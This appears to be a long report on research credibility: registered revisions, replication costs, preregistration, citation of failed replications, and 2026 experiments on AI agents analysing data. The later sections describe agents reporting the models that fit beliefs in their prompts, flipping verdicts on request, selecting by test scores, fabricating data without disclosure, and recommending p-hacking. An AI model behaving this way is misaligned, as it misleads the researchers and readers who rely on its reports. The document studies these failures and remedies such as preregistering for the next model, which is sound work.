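The Center's other project, a policy called registered revisions, applies the same principle to new analyses that reviewers request. Suppose the psychologist has submitted her finished walking study, and a reviewer asks whether the benefit remains if she excludes the students who slept badly. In ordinary review, the journal may reject the paper if the benefit disappears, so she has a reason to try several definitions of "slept badly" and report the one that gives the most favorable result. Under registered revisions, she sends the editor a plan that states the definition and the test before she runs the analysis. If the editor approves the plan, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the new analysis shows.

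A journal can assign registered revisions at random because the manuscript already exists. The Center for Open Science's *The Registered Revisions Project* describes a trial in which authors whose reviewers ask for new data or analyses are randomly assigned either to write a revision plan or to go through review as usual. The main outcome is the time from submission to the final decision. The Center also records how many manuscripts reach a decision, how often authors report null results, and what authors and editors think of the process.

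The Center first planned a single trial across many journals. In *What is in the Registered Revisions Meta Trial Development and Pilot Report?*, Haber (2026) writes that this trial never launched because journals had too little incentive to join, the single design was too inflexible, and coordinating the journals was too difficult. The Center then let each journal run its own small trial with a shared protocol, ethics approval, software and analysis code, so that it could combine the results later. Haber compares this to clinical trials that recruit patients at many hospitals.

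Seven journals tried the new design, including *Collabra: Psychology*, *Leadership Quarterly* and *Science & Medicine in Football*. The Center released its report on the pilot in September 2026. By the end of May 2025, 141 authors had agreed to take part, but only 24 manuscripts had entered the trial and five had reached a final decision. Editors were broadly positive. The pilot shows that journals can run such a trial, but it is far too small to establish whether the policy works.

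A larger trial will need many more journals. Suppose authors report a null result in 20% of ordinary revisions and 40% of registered ones. Detecting that difference with 80% power takes about 82 manuscripts in each group. If only 24 of every 141 consenting authors have an eligible manuscript, as in the pilot, the Center would need nearly 1,000 authors to agree. That estimate may be too high, since some of the 141 manuscripts could still have become eligible later.

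If the trials succeed, they can show whether a promise to publish changes what authors report when a reviewer asks for more data or analysis. That would be the first experimental evidence for one part of the reasoning behind registered reports. It would apply best to requests for new data, because an author who already has the data can run the requested analysis in a few minutes, see the result, and then write a plan to fit it.

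Trials of registered revisions can't measure most of what a full registered report is supposed to do. By the time a reviewer asks about sleep, the psychologist has already chosen her sample size and main analysis and decided that the study was worth submitting. The nineteen laboratories with null results never submitted anything to the journal. Full registered reports could still work even if registered revisions make no difference, because reviewers assess the plan before researchers make those choices.

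## The costs of checking and the effects of delay

Replications in cancer biology cost about $30,000 per completed experiment, and the work on each paper took nearly four years on average. Preregistration mainly takes authors time, and for a registered report they must also wait for approval before they can start. This money and time achieve little if nobody acts on the results, and citation records suggest that researchers keep citing papers that failed to replicate almost as often as before.

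### Money and time in the cancer biology project

The cancer biology project recorded its costs in unusual detail. Errington, Denis and colleagues report in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* that they initially budgeted $25,000 per paper. The estimate had risen to $35,750 when peer review of the plans began and to $42,017 when data collection began. The final average was $52,574, more than twice the original budget. Partway through the project, Grens reported in *Reproducibility Initiative Shrinks* that rising costs had cut the target from 50 papers to 37. In the end, 29 papers had approved plans.

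The experiments cost $1,524,640 in total, and the price of a check depends on what one counts.

| Unit | Number | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with an approved plan | 29 | $52,574 |
| Papers with at least one completed experiment | 23 | $66,289 |
| Completed experiments | 50 | $30,493 |
| Effects tested | 158 | $9,650 |

Errington and colleagues describe the $53,000 average as a cost per experiment in one passage and as a cost per paper in their appendix. Only the second description is consistent with the total cost.

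An effect is the closest thing here to a single claim, so checking a claim cost a little under $10,000. This is an underestimate because it leaves out donated reagents, discounts from some laboratories, and the salary costs of the people who ran the project, which grew as the work took longer. Reviewers and original authors presumably worked for free too. The total does include money spent on experiments that the team had to abandon, an expense that anyone planning a similar project should expect.

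The whole process took 197 weeks on average, of which the experiments took only 90. Designing the replication took 30 weeks, reviewing the plan 19, preparation 12, analysis and writing 24, and the final review 22. Some of the delay was administrative. In one case the original authors agreed to share a plasmid (a small ring of DNA), but after more than a year the institutions still had not settled the legal agreement, and the team rebuilt the plasmid itself. Finding a laboratory was quicker. The project used a marketplace with standard contracts already in place, and quotes arrived in six days on average.

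### People and years in SCORE

According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), the SCORE programme began in 2019, involved 865 researchers and published its main results in 2026. The number of researchers gives a rough idea of the labour involved.

| Check | Co-authors | Papers checked | Co-authors per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
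| Reproduction | 128 | 143 | 0.9 |
| Replication | 292 | 164 | 1.8 |
| Reanalysis | 491 | 100 | 4.9 |

Reanalysis looks the most labor-intensive only because SCORE aimed to have at least five analysts for every paper. The table probably understates the work involved in replication, since a co-author who recruits participants has more to do than one who runs existing code. Some people also worked on more than one kind of check.

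### Who funds replications

The Dutch Research Council was the first national funder to offer grants for replication. Lakens (2016), who proposed the idea, recalls reminding the Council that it had a legal duty to improve the quality of research as well as to stimulate new work. About four years later, the Council set aside €3 million over three years. At the cancer project's average price per paper, and treating euros and dollars as equal, that would pay for about 57 papers.

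In *How Research Funders Can Support Replication*, de Bruïne, Hillebrink and de Man (2026) look back after ten years and write that researchers still have strong reasons to produce new findings and little reason to revisit influential ones. They accept that science would move very slowly if everyone waited for certainty before publishing, but they worry about the effort researchers waste when they build on unreliable work.

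In *Replication studies in the Netherlands* (2024), Dutch researchers who have carried out replications argue that a replicator often has to improve parts of the original study, even if this means departing from its protocol. A funder who budgets only for repeating the old procedure may therefore budget too little. If the replication fails, defenders of the original finding can also attribute the failure to these changes.

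Dutch funding has since grown. In December 2025, the funder Open Science NL awarded grants to 45 projects from a budget of €35 million, though this round also covered infrastructure, according to VU Amsterdam's *Open Science NL grants for open science infrastructure and replication studies* (2025). In the United States, Aaron Brown complains in Reason's *The NIH plan to strengthen ‘replication and reproducibility’ will not check anything* (2026) that the National Institutes of Health asked its own grantees whether it should audit them. Grantees know better than most what an audit would cost, but they also have a stake in whether one happens.

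### What preregistration costs authors

Sarafoglou, Kovacs and colleagues (2022), in *A survey on how preregistration affects the research workflow*, asked 299 researchers who had published preregistered studies how preregistration had affected their work. They also asked 56 researchers who had never preregistered what effects they would expect. Nearly all respondents worked in psychology. They rated the effects from 1 to 7, where 4 meant no effect and higher ratings meant a better effect.

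| Aspect of the work | Experience of those who had preregistered | Expectation of those who had not |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis plan | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Hypotheses | 5.6 | 5.1 |
| Study design | 5.3 | 4.8 |
| Collaboration in the team | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Work-related stress | 3.7 | 3.1 |
| Length of the project | 3.1 | 3.0 |

Survey respondents agreed that preregistration makes projects longer, whether or not they had tried it. One wrote that it "improves quality, which causes more work, as it should be". The two groups disagreed more about its benefits to researchers. Of those who had tried it, 88% would recommend it to colleagues, compared with 45% of the others.

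The ratings probably make preregistration look better than it is. Everyone in the experienced group had published at least one preregistered study, so the survey missed people who tried it and gave up. Researchers who had preregistered but not yet published gave ratings between those of the experienced and inexperienced groups, as one would expect if the people with the best experiences were the most likely to finish. Fewer than 3% of the researchers without experience answered, and Sarafoglou and colleagues suggest that an invitation from known supporters of preregistration may have discouraged some. The survey also didn't measure hours or weeks, so researchers can't use it to estimate how much time to set aside.

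The survey was itself preregistered, and its authors ran into the problem they were studying. They had planned for the number of researchers without experience to be at least 90% of the number with it. After nearly 2,000 invitations it was 19%, and they stopped recruiting because they had run out of time and resources. They disclosed the change in a few sentences.

Some of the extra work of preregistration may just be work done earlier. A doctoral researcher at Newcastle University says fellow students would like to preregister but feel they have no time, yet found that preregistering saved time because the analysis scripts were ready before the data arrived. This is one person's experience, but it fits the survey's finding that the analysis plan benefited most.

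### Waiting for approval

In the cancer project, registered reports took 19 weeks on average to be approved, including time spent on revisions, and half took between 15 and 24 weeks. After a wait of 19 weeks, a student with six months for a project would have seven weeks left, and a researcher with a one-year grant would have used more than a third of the grant period. A simple psychology experiment may be approved faster, because the cancer plans described complicated laboratory work and the journal invited the original authors to help review them.

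Syed and Frankenhuis (2025), in *Improving research on developmental psychopathology with Registered Reports*, say there are no good data on whether registered reports take longer overall, partly because it is hard to decide what to compare them with. An ordinary paper may go to several journals before one accepts it. The two rounds of review in the cancer project took 41 weeks in total, and an ordinary paper would take about as long if one journal rejected it after 20 weeks and another accepted it after 20 more. But a researcher who submits an ordinary paper already has her results and can start something else, while one who submits a registered report has to wait 19 weeks before she can begin the study.

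PCI Registered Reports offers scheduled review to shorten this wait. It finds reviewers before the authors' expected submission date, which saves weeks of searching after the plan is submitted. Authors still have to revise, though, and none of the 32 plans from the cancer project passed review without revision.

Funders can also combine their own review with the journal's. Errington and colleagues mention programmes at the Children's Tumor Foundation and the Flu Lab in which one review leads to both a grant and in-principle acceptance. Researchers don't use up a grant while they wait, because the money comes with the acceptance. They still have to write the full plan before they get any funding, which is easier for those with permanent jobs.

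Syed and Frankenhuis point out that universities in the United States and several other countries already assess doctoral students in a way similar to Registered Reports. A committee approves the student's proposal, and the degree depends on carrying it out well, whatever the results. A student could send the same proposal to a journal, but would have to satisfy two groups of reviewers who may want different studies.

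### Laboratory biology

In *When and how is preregistration in experimental biology worth the effort?*, Amaral, Carneiro and colleagues (2026) note the low uptake of preregistration in the life sciences and ask whether researchers could adapt the format to suit their needs. Pick and colleagues cite an informal survey in which fewer than 1% of ecology and evolutionary biology studies from 2023 included a preregistration, compared with 7–16% in psychology in 2022.

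One likely reason is that laboratory plans often don't work as written. The cancer project's protocols had passed expert review, but 51 of the 76 experiments the team started needed changes, and it could make all of them in only 21 experiments. In one experiment, mice didn't grow the tumours needed for the next step, so the team had to change the source of the cells and how it infected them. These experiments repeated published work, so a biologist trying something for the first time should expect more surprises, and a detailed plan may be out of date within weeks.

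A researcher could explore freely and register only the last experiment, the one that tests her main claim. This adds one experiment to her work and gives readers one test that was planned before the results were known. It is less useful if the paper's argument depends on a chain of ten experiments, because readers have to take the other nine on trust.

Neves and Amaral (2020), in *Addressing selective reporting of experiments through predefined exclusion criteria*, suggest a smaller commitment. Life scientists often leave out experiments that "did not work", so Neves and Amaral propose deciding beforehand what would justify leaving one out. For example, a laboratory could discard any run in which a drug known to kill the cells left them alive. Such a rule takes minutes to write and the laboratory can reuse it, but it does not limit how researchers analyse the runs they keep.

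Sarafoglou and colleagues mention another option, analysis blinding, in which researchers develop their analysis on data altered to hide the effect, for instance by shuffling the outcomes. They can then deal with unexpected problems in the data without seeing which solution favours their hypothesis. Readers have to trust that nobody looked at the real data first.

The possible savings are large. Pick and colleagues cite estimates that 45% of ecology research never reaches publication and that poor design wastes 67% of what does. If both are right, only about 18% of the research is both published and well designed. An ordinary preregistration would probably prevent little of this waste, because no expert reviews the design. Advance review could prevent more, but biologists would have to wait for it.

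### The years between a claim and its check

By the time a large project tests a claim, other researchers have usually had years to build on it.

| Project | Original papers | Main results | Delay in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 2008 | 2015 | 7 |
| Economics | 2011–2014 | 2016 | 2–5 |
| *Nature* and *Science* | 2010–2015 | 2018 | 3–8 |
| Cancer biology | 2010–2012 | 2021 | 9–11 |
| SCORE | 2009–2018 | 2026 | 8–17 |

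The cancer project published some individual results from 2017. These delays also apply only to the few claims that somebody tested.

People outside research may act on a claim before it has been checked. *Reproducibility* (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, 2025) describes a 2010 paper by the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff that linked high debt to slow growth. It appeared soon after the financial crisis, and supporters of cuts to public spending used it as evidence. Other researchers later found missing data and calculation errors, and they saw no common pattern across the countries when they analysed the data correctly.

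The European Union set its debt limit of 60% of GDP in 1992, before the paper was published, and governments had other reasons to cut spending. Nobody knows how much an earlier check would have changed, but it would have required only the original data and someone willing to go through the calculations.

### After a failed replication

In 2021 Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy used the large replication projects in psychology, economics, and the journals *Nature* and *Science* to compare citations of papers that replicated with citations of papers that did not. The papers that failed to replicate had more citations, and the difference did not change after the failures became public. Only 12% of later citations of those papers acknowledged the failure. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers may apply lower standards when a result is interesting, which would explain why weak findings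 attract so much attention.

Paul von Hippel tracked citations of 98 articles that the 2015 psychology project had tried to replicate. Compared with a successful replication, a failed one reduced an article's later citations by 5–9%, a difference that could be due to chance. Fewer than 3% of the articles that cited the originals also cited the replication. One explanation is that the project reported all its results in a single paper, so a researcher looking up one study could easily miss its replication.

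This excuse does not apply to the four cases that Tom Hardwicke and colleagues examined, where large, prominent replications strongly contradicted well-known psychology findings. Favourable citations of the original studies fell only slightly, and most articles that cited those studies did not mention the replication. Researchers may cite a finding without believing it, and they can reasonably defend one after a single failed replication. But about half of the articles that mentioned the replication and still cited the original favourably gave no explicit defence of it.

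Some of the resistance to a replication starts before it is published. In one of the cancer replications, reviewers did not object to a plan to use different cell lines from the same type of tumour. After the results were not significant, reviewers suggested the cell lines as an explanation and wanted the team to call the replication "inconclusive". The team mentioned the possibility but refused to call the replication inconclusive.

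Whether a replication is worth its cost also depends on how people respond to it. Checking a cancer paper cost $52,574, and about 60% of the positive effects failed to meet most of the project's criteria. If every failure ended further work on the finding, a check would pay for itself once the planned follow-up research cost more than about $88,000. If each failure cut that spending by only 7%, the middle of von Hippel's range for citations, the threshold would be about $1.25 million. This calculation is rough because it uses a figure from psychology, assumes that every failed replication is correct, and gives no value to successful ones.

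Deterrence has the same weakness. If a failed replication does the original author almost no harm, the penalty in the deterrence condition is close to zero, and checking more claims will not discourage anyone.

### Who pays, and who uses the result

| Mechanism | Who pays | When | What they buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replication | Funders and replication teams | Usually years after publication | New evidence about a few claims |
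| Reproduction or reanalysis | Authors who prepare the files, and whoever runs the check | Any time after the data are available | A test of the calculations or the choice of analysis |
| Preregistration | Authors | Before data collection | A record that readers can compare with the paper |
| Registered report | Authors, reviewers and editors | Before data collection and again afterwards | A plan that the journal enforces, and publication of null results |

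AI agents are lowering the price of reproduction and reanalysis, but they can't make a reader open a preregistration or mention a failed replication.

Errington and colleagues think that even a little money for replication could have a large effect if funders spent it on the few findings that attract major investment. This would help most if the investors were committed to using the result. The drug company Amgen had that commitment when it investigated 53 breakthrough papers as possible starting points for new treatments. De Bruïne, Hillebrink and de Man recall that only six held up, even though Amgen's scientists sometimes worked alongside the original researchers. Amgen paid for those checks itself and would have lost far more money by ignoring them.

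## Experiments on how AI agents analyse data and report results

AI agents that analyse data and write up the findings can report results selectively, which precommitment is supposed to prevent. In experiments from 2026, agents that tried many analyses and reported one tended to report a result that fitted the belief in their instructions, and most of these analyses passed review. A stated belief made little difference when agents wrote a plan first and the researchers counted every model. Some systems that write whole papers also invented data.

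### Opposed beliefs and the same data

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave AI agents the same data and question but different beliefs. Their July 2026 study covered four disputed questions: how immigration affects support for the welfare state, how coffee affects health, how social media affects teenagers' mental health, and how the balance between two groups of gut bacteria affects body weight. The agents were copies of Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each agent's instructions stated, in a short paragraph, a belief that real researchers hold, and then requested a rigorous analysis of the data without specifying a particular result.

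Miao and colleagues ran 160 agents, 20 for each of the two opposed beliefs on each question. Each agent fitted ten statistical models per round for ten rounds, looking at the results before starting the next round. It then chose one of its 100 models as its finding.

On immigration, the agents can be compared with people, because 42 of the human teams that had analysed the same survey had a known position on the issue. Pro- and anti-immigration teams estimated how much support for welfare changes with each percentage-point rise in the immigrant share, and their estimates differed by an average of 2.8 percentage points. Among the agents the gap was 2.0 points, or 72% of the human gap. The agents' gap presumably depends on how strongly their instructions express the belief, so the 72% isn't a general measure of how biased agents are compared with people.

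The agents also appeared much more certain than the human teams when they disagreed. The two sides' average test statistics differed by 5.7 among the agents and by 0.6 among the human teams, and a statistic of about 2 is enough to make a single result significant. One likely reason is that an agent with 100 models to choose from can often find an estimate that supports its side and also looks precise.

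Opposed agents also diverged on the other three questions. Codex, running GPT-5.4, produced a similar gap on immigration.

### How the gap grew

In the first round, agents with opposed beliefs got almost identical average results on all four questions. Their averages moved apart over later rounds as they tried different models, and moved further apart when each agent chose which model to report. Exploration and selection both contributed substantially to the gap on every question.

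The agents' logs show that an anti-immigration agent and a pro-immigration agent both began with simple regressions and found small negative associations between immigration and support for welfare. The first recorded them as a consistent negative effect. The second attributed them to other differences between countries and decided to compare each country with itself over time. That adjustment is sensible, and the first agent could have made it too. Across all the models the agents fitted, it made a positive result slightly less likely, so the pro-immigration agent had not chosen a method that guaranteed one. Its stated belief seems to have influenced which results it questioned.

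Other choices had more predictable effects. Statistical models that measured immigration by the number of immigrants living in a country tended to give negative results, while those that used the number arriving tended to give positive ones. Pro-immigration agents had about twice the odds of using arrivals. This extends Gelman and Loken's forking-paths problem, since the analysis depended on the agents' instructions as well as on the data.

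Selection added to this. On every question, the models that agents chose to report fitted the agents' stated beliefs better than the average model from their tenth round did.

A gap in real data might still mean that each side had found part of the truth, since immigration could raise support for welfare in some ways and lower it in others. Miao and colleagues therefore shuffled the immigration figures among about 107 combinations of country and survey year, which broke any systematic link with people's attitudes. Agents with opposed beliefs still reported opposed effects, with a gap of 0.8 points, or 40% of the gap in the real data. This gap must have come from the choice of analysis, because there was no real effect to find. The rest of the gap in the real data may reflect conflicts between patterns there, such as the one between immigrant numbers and arrivals, which would give the agents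 more to choose from.

In another version, every agent had to estimate the effect of the number of immigrants on a single combined welfare score, and the gap was similar. A plan that names only the outcome and the main explanatory variable would therefore leave an agent enough freedom to reach the answer its instructions favour. Many of the human plans in the *Psychological Science* project were similarly incomplete.

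### What reviewers could see

Miao and colleagues then asked reviewers whether each reported analysis contained an error serious enough to make its estimate untrustworthy. Codex, running GPT-5.4, found no such error in 137 of the 160 analyses (86%), and it passed the two sides about equally often. People with doctoral-level training in statistics or related fields reviewed a sample of 40, with three reviewers for each analysis, and at least two of the three passed 31 of them (78%).

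These pass rates may be somewhat too high. Another agent had already checked each analysis and, where necessary, repaired its uncertainty calculation. Reviewers also saw a summary about as detailed as the methods in a typical paper, rather than the code. The human reviewers often disagreed with one another, and Codex agreed with their majority on 28 of the 40 analyses, fewer than the 31 it would have matched by passing everything.

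Codex's verdicts are therefore weak evidence, but the human ratings support the main point that most of these analyses looked acceptable when judged one at a time. Reviewers could not tell from the summary of a chosen model how it compared with the other 99.

Each run took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68, or less than two cents per model. At that price, all 160 runs would cost about $270.

### A new verdict from the same estimates

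Alizadeh and colleagues examined an agent's estimates separately from the verdict it draws from them, since either can go wrong. In June 2026 they reported 20 runs each of Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5 on the immigration question. In every run, the agent wrote a plan, fitted its models and then stated whether the evidence supported the hypothesis that immigration reduces support for social policy. The researchers repeated the runs with a prompt asking for the defensible results that best fitted the hypothesis.

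| | Claude Code, neutral | Claude Code, asked for support | Codex, neutral | Codex, asked for support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models with a significant negative effect | 18.7% | 26.0% | 23.4% | 24.7% |
| Runs whose verdict supported the hypothesis | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Plans with an explicit decision rule | 11 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

The estimates changed only slightly with the prompt, by amounts that chance could explain. But the share of Claude Code's verdicts that supported the hypothesis rose from 10% to 90%, so someone who read only the conclusions would think the evidence had become much stronger.

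A decision rule states in advance what would count as support, such as a significant negative effect on at least four of six outcomes. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the shift mainly to missing rules. When the prompt asked for support, 12 Claude Code plans had no rule, and at least ten of those led to a supportive verdict.

Their figures also imply that at least six of the eight plans with a rule led to one, compared with none of 11 under the neutral prompt, so writing a rule down was not enough. The number of conclusions that quoted a rule from the plan fell from 10 of 20 to 2 of 20. One conclusion used a new rule, introduced after the results were known, under which 16 of 18 estimates in the expected direction counted as support. Another was based on a looser count instead of the test that its plan had made primary. Audits of human preregistrations similarly found that a plan does little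 if the final report can ignore it.

Codex's verdicts, by contrast, hardly moved, even though none of its neutral plans and only three of the others contained an explicit rule section. It did use rules that either of two results could satisfy more often, in five runs instead of one. Something other than written rules must have kept its verdicts stable, perhaps how the model responds to such requests.

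This prompt was an open request for selective reporting, so the experiment measures whether agents comply, not how often they would report selectively without being asked. It also covers only one question, with 20 runs for each agent and prompt.

### When a stated belief changes the estimates

Alizadeh and colleagues also tested a prompt that made no request and only described the agent as a social scientist who believes that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies and who favours tougher immigration laws. The average estimate moved slightly away from that belief for both agents, from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations. Supportive verdicts rose from two to five of 20 for Claude Code and from three to four for Codex, and chance could explain both changes.

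Miao and colleagues found a clear effect of stated beliefs in data from the same survey. The results most likely conflict because the two experiments were designed differently. Miao's agents used the results of each round to choose the next models, and had to report one model out of 100. Alizadeh's agents wrote a plan before fitting anything, and the researchers averaged all the estimates from each run, so an agent could not change the average by choosing which model to emphasise. Miao's first round, when agents had no earlier results to react to, also showed almost no gap.

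Other differences between the studies could have contributed. Miao and colleagues compared two opposite beliefs, while Alizadeh and colleagues compared one belief with a neutral prompt, which would make any gap smaller. The studies also used different AI models. The plan cannot be the full explanation, because under the neutral prompt every Claude Code run fitted more statistical models than its plan implied, 2.6 times as many on average. Running Miao's ten rounds with and without a written plan would help to show how much the plan matters.

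An earlier study fits this explanation. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, February 2026) reported 4,946 analyses by agents running Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Qwen3. The agents tested one hypothesis on each of three datasets: one on players' skin tone and referees' red cards, one on AI assistance and programming speed, and one on television news and political views. The researchers told the agents which quantity to estimate but left the rest of the analysis to them.

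Describing the hypothesis as plausible instead of implausible made only a modest difference, but asking agents to look for support made a large one. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher, depending on the dataset, under the most confirmation-seeking instructions than under the most sceptical ones.

Bertran and colleagues had an AI auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, read the full record of every run, partly because some agents in pilot runs had confidently reported results they had made up and others had recalled published findings instead of analysing the data. The auditor rejected 21–23% of the runs with neutral or belief-only instructions and more than half of those with instructions to seek confirmation. Removing the rejected runs reduced the difference in results between instructions but did not eliminate it.

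### Systems that write whole papers

Some AI systems also choose the question, run the experiments and write the paper. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two that do machine learning research, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They used each system's default models, except that they had OpenAI's o3-mini write the code for The AI Scientist v2.

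Machine-learning researchers train methods on one part of their data, use a second part (the validation set) to choose between them, and keep a third part (the test set) for the final score. Choosing a method by its test score is the field's version of p-hacking.

Both systems pick from several candidate studies, so Luo and colleagues gave each one sets of five finished candidates. At first, the candidate with the best training and validation scores also had the best test score. The researchers then reversed the test scores and changed nothing else. A system that did not use test scores would have kept choosing the same candidates.

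| System | Chose the best candidate, original scores | Chose the best candidate, reversed test scores | Chose the worst candidate, original scores | Chose the worst candidate, reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | 78.5% | 43.5% | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 82.0% | 31.5% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

"Best" and "worst" here refer to the training and validation scores. Both systems clearly used the test scores, and The AI Scientist v2 relied on them heavily.

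This would inflate a published result more when the test set is small. Suppose five methods are each right 70% of the time, and their test scores differ only by luck. Reporting the highest score would overstate accuracy by about 2.4 percentage points with 500 test examples, but by only half a point with the 10,000 that Luo and colleagues used.

The AI Scientist v2 also made convenient choices before it had any results. When it could see the best previous score on each dataset, it chose 47% of its datasets from the easiest of five levels, compared with 18% when it could not see the scores. This resembles what Maziarz calls pre-hacking. Agent Laboratory mostly took the first four datasets on the list.

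Luo and colleagues found the invented data while looking for a different kind of cheating. They had mislabelled 20% or 30% of the examples, so that a score well above 80% or 70% would suggest that a system had looked at the test answers early. Neither system had done so, but in five of its 20 runs The AI Scientist v2 used only part of the data or made up its own. Three of those runs reported perfect scores. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of its 20 runs, and neither resulting paper mentioned it.

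In May 2026, *Science* covered a conference talk that Shah gave about these results. Some later accounts could be mistaken for reports of a new experiment. Jones (2026), in *AI科研智能体违反科研诚信准则*, a Chinese translation of the *Science* article, adds that the systems sometimes made up data when the real data got lost between modules. Samuel Schmidgall, who helped develop Agent Laboratory, told Jones the findings deserve serious attention. Jeff Clune, a co-developer of The AI Scientist, said his team does not advise researchers to submit the system's output unchanged.

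A reader of the finished papers would have had little chance of noticing these flaws. In a test where half the projects had a given flaw, Luo and colleagues asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to identify which ones. It was right 51% of the time with only the paper, about the same as guessing, and 74% when it also had the logs and code. The researchers had inserted some of the flaws by hand, so these figures may not carry over to flaws that arise naturally.

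### Newer systems

Both of those systems are old for this field, but newer agents still have trouble reporting their work accurately. *Into the Unknown* (Kim and colleagues, October 2026) asked AI agents to write follow-ups to recent scientific papers whose experiments run on computers. According to *Beyond fabrication* (2026), nine agents produced 135 papers, and GPT-6 Astra graded them. Only 21 (16%) met every criterion for research integrity, such as whether the reported numbers match the recorded outputs and whether the described method matches the code. This standard is strict, because a paper fails if it misses a single criterion. If there were 20 independent criteria, agents that met each one 91% of the time would have about the same pass rate.

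虎嗅网's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Nature Portfolio article that a Chinese news site republished, describes a test by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton. They gave a system running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two machine-learning papers, with six days and $3,000 of computing for each. Encouragingly, the system caught its own fabrications and did not exploit loopholes in the task. But it settled on hypotheses too early and reviewed its own work too leniently, and the original authors gave its two papers scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

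*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a much larger experiment, which Schmidgall co-led. For twelve weeks, 936 agents, about two-thirds of them running on Claude models, shared a preprint server and reviewed one another's studies. In the first laboratory to take part, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. That is a good sign, though we can't tell from it how many claims needed correcting. An agent can also correct every wrong number in a paper and still report its most favourable analysis.

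### A/B tests at Meta

*Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026), a November 2026 report from Meta, shows that problem in everyday business use. It describes an agent that helps Meta's staff retrieve and interpret the results of A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on randomly chosen groups of users. The language model chooses which procedures to run, but ordinary code calculates every number in the agent's reports, so the model has little opportunity to make up a result.

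In a number of sessions, the agent nevertheless recommended p-hacking, for example by removing days with unfavourable readings. Sometimes the staff had asked for this, because they were looking for any seven-day period with a significant result. If a change to the product has no effect and the test runs for 28 days, the chance that at least one of the four separate weeks is significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. Searching all 22 overlapping seven-day periods raises that chance further. The agent's conclusion could therefore be wrong even if every number it reported was correct.

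Daley and colleagues show that this problem occurs in practice, but they don't say how often or which model the agent used. They also cite Asher and colleagues (2026), who found that coding agents that refuse to p-hack may agree if the user rewords the request.

Before Meta had the agent, each comparison took an analyst hours, which limited how many anyone could try. Now trying a new metric, subgroup or time window takes one request and a few seconds.

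## Tests and proposals of precommitment for AI outputs

A preregistration is credible because the researcher files it before the data exist. AI agents usually analyse data that already exist, so someone can run an analysis many times in private and then register the version that worked. One remedy is to register an analysis for an unreleased language model. In the first tests, about three-quarters of manipulated results did not carry over to the new model. Other proposals rely on public registries, complete logs, data that someone else withholds, or a comparison with the analyses that could have been run.

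### Twenty private tries

Suppose walking has no effect on memory. The psychologist already has her students' data, and she asks an agent to test twenty independent measures of recall. The twenty tests would cost about 34 cents at the price per model in Miao and colleagues' experiment, and the chance that at least one comes out significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If one does, she registers that measure, repeats the test as if she had planned it, and publishes a paper that matches its plan in every detail.

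If the researcher had to recruit new students after registering, the false effect would reappear in the same direction only 2.5% of the time. But her registered test reuses the data from her private test, so it always succeeds.

### Registering for the next model

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, June 2026) proposes that researchers commit in advance to an analysis using the next language model, which they cannot have tried. The protocol is for studies that use a language model to measure outcomes, for example to judge from food diaries whether people ate less. The model's answers can depend on how the researcher words the prompt, so she could keep rewording it until she gets the effect she wants.

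Under the protocol, the researcher develops her procedure on current models. She then registers the full procedure, including the prompt, the settings and the statistical test, along with a rule for which future models are eligible. When a company releases the first eligible model, she runs the registered analysis on it.

The eligibility rule has to be precise enough for an outsider to apply it to any new release. Thomas and colleagues suggest naming families of models, setting limits on price, benchmark scores and the share of unusable answers, and deciding in advance what to do about an entirely new family. If the rule were vague, a researcher could find a reason to reject an inconvenient model and wait for another.

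The protocol was tested on two questions with known answers. One used 100 peer reviews from 2020, before language models were widely available, so a model should have labelled none of them as AI-written. The other used 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days. Nobody had tried to change what the participants ate, so the second day should have had fewer calories in about half the pairs.

Thomas and colleagues put both questions to 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, using 11 configurations of prompts and settings. Some prompts were neutral, and others nudged the model towards the false conclusion. A configuration counted as a successful hack if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or chose the second day in at least 53% of the diary pairs. The researchers then checked whether a successful configuration also worked on the next model released.

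| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| Successful hacks | 23 | 44 |
| Failed to carry over | 17 (73.9%) | 32 (72.7%) |
| 95% confidence interval | 53.5–87.5% | 58.2–83.7% |
| Hacks in the preregistered test | 1 | 6 |
| Failed to carry over in the preregistered test | 1 | 5 |

They also followed their own protocol, which they registered on 25 March 2026 after trying 14 of the models. Six days later, xAI released Grok 4.20, the first eligible model. Six of the seven hacks that had worked on the previous model failed on it. With only seven cases, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 50% to nearly 100%.

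The protocol adds little delay. Someone who registered on a random day during the study would have waited a median of 10 days for the next model. The protocol also did not seem to hide real effects. When Thomas and colleagues resampled the diaries to create a true difference, the next model confirmed it about as often as a second run of the same model did.

### Why some hacks carried over

About a quarter of the hacks still worked when the model changed, and for the food diaries this may be mostly chance. A model that picked days at random would choose the second day in at least 53 of 100 pairs about 31% of the time. In the published results, 44 of 184 usable combinations of model and configuration (24%) reached that threshold. A configuration that worked on one model also worked on the next 27% of the time, hardly more often than any other configuration.

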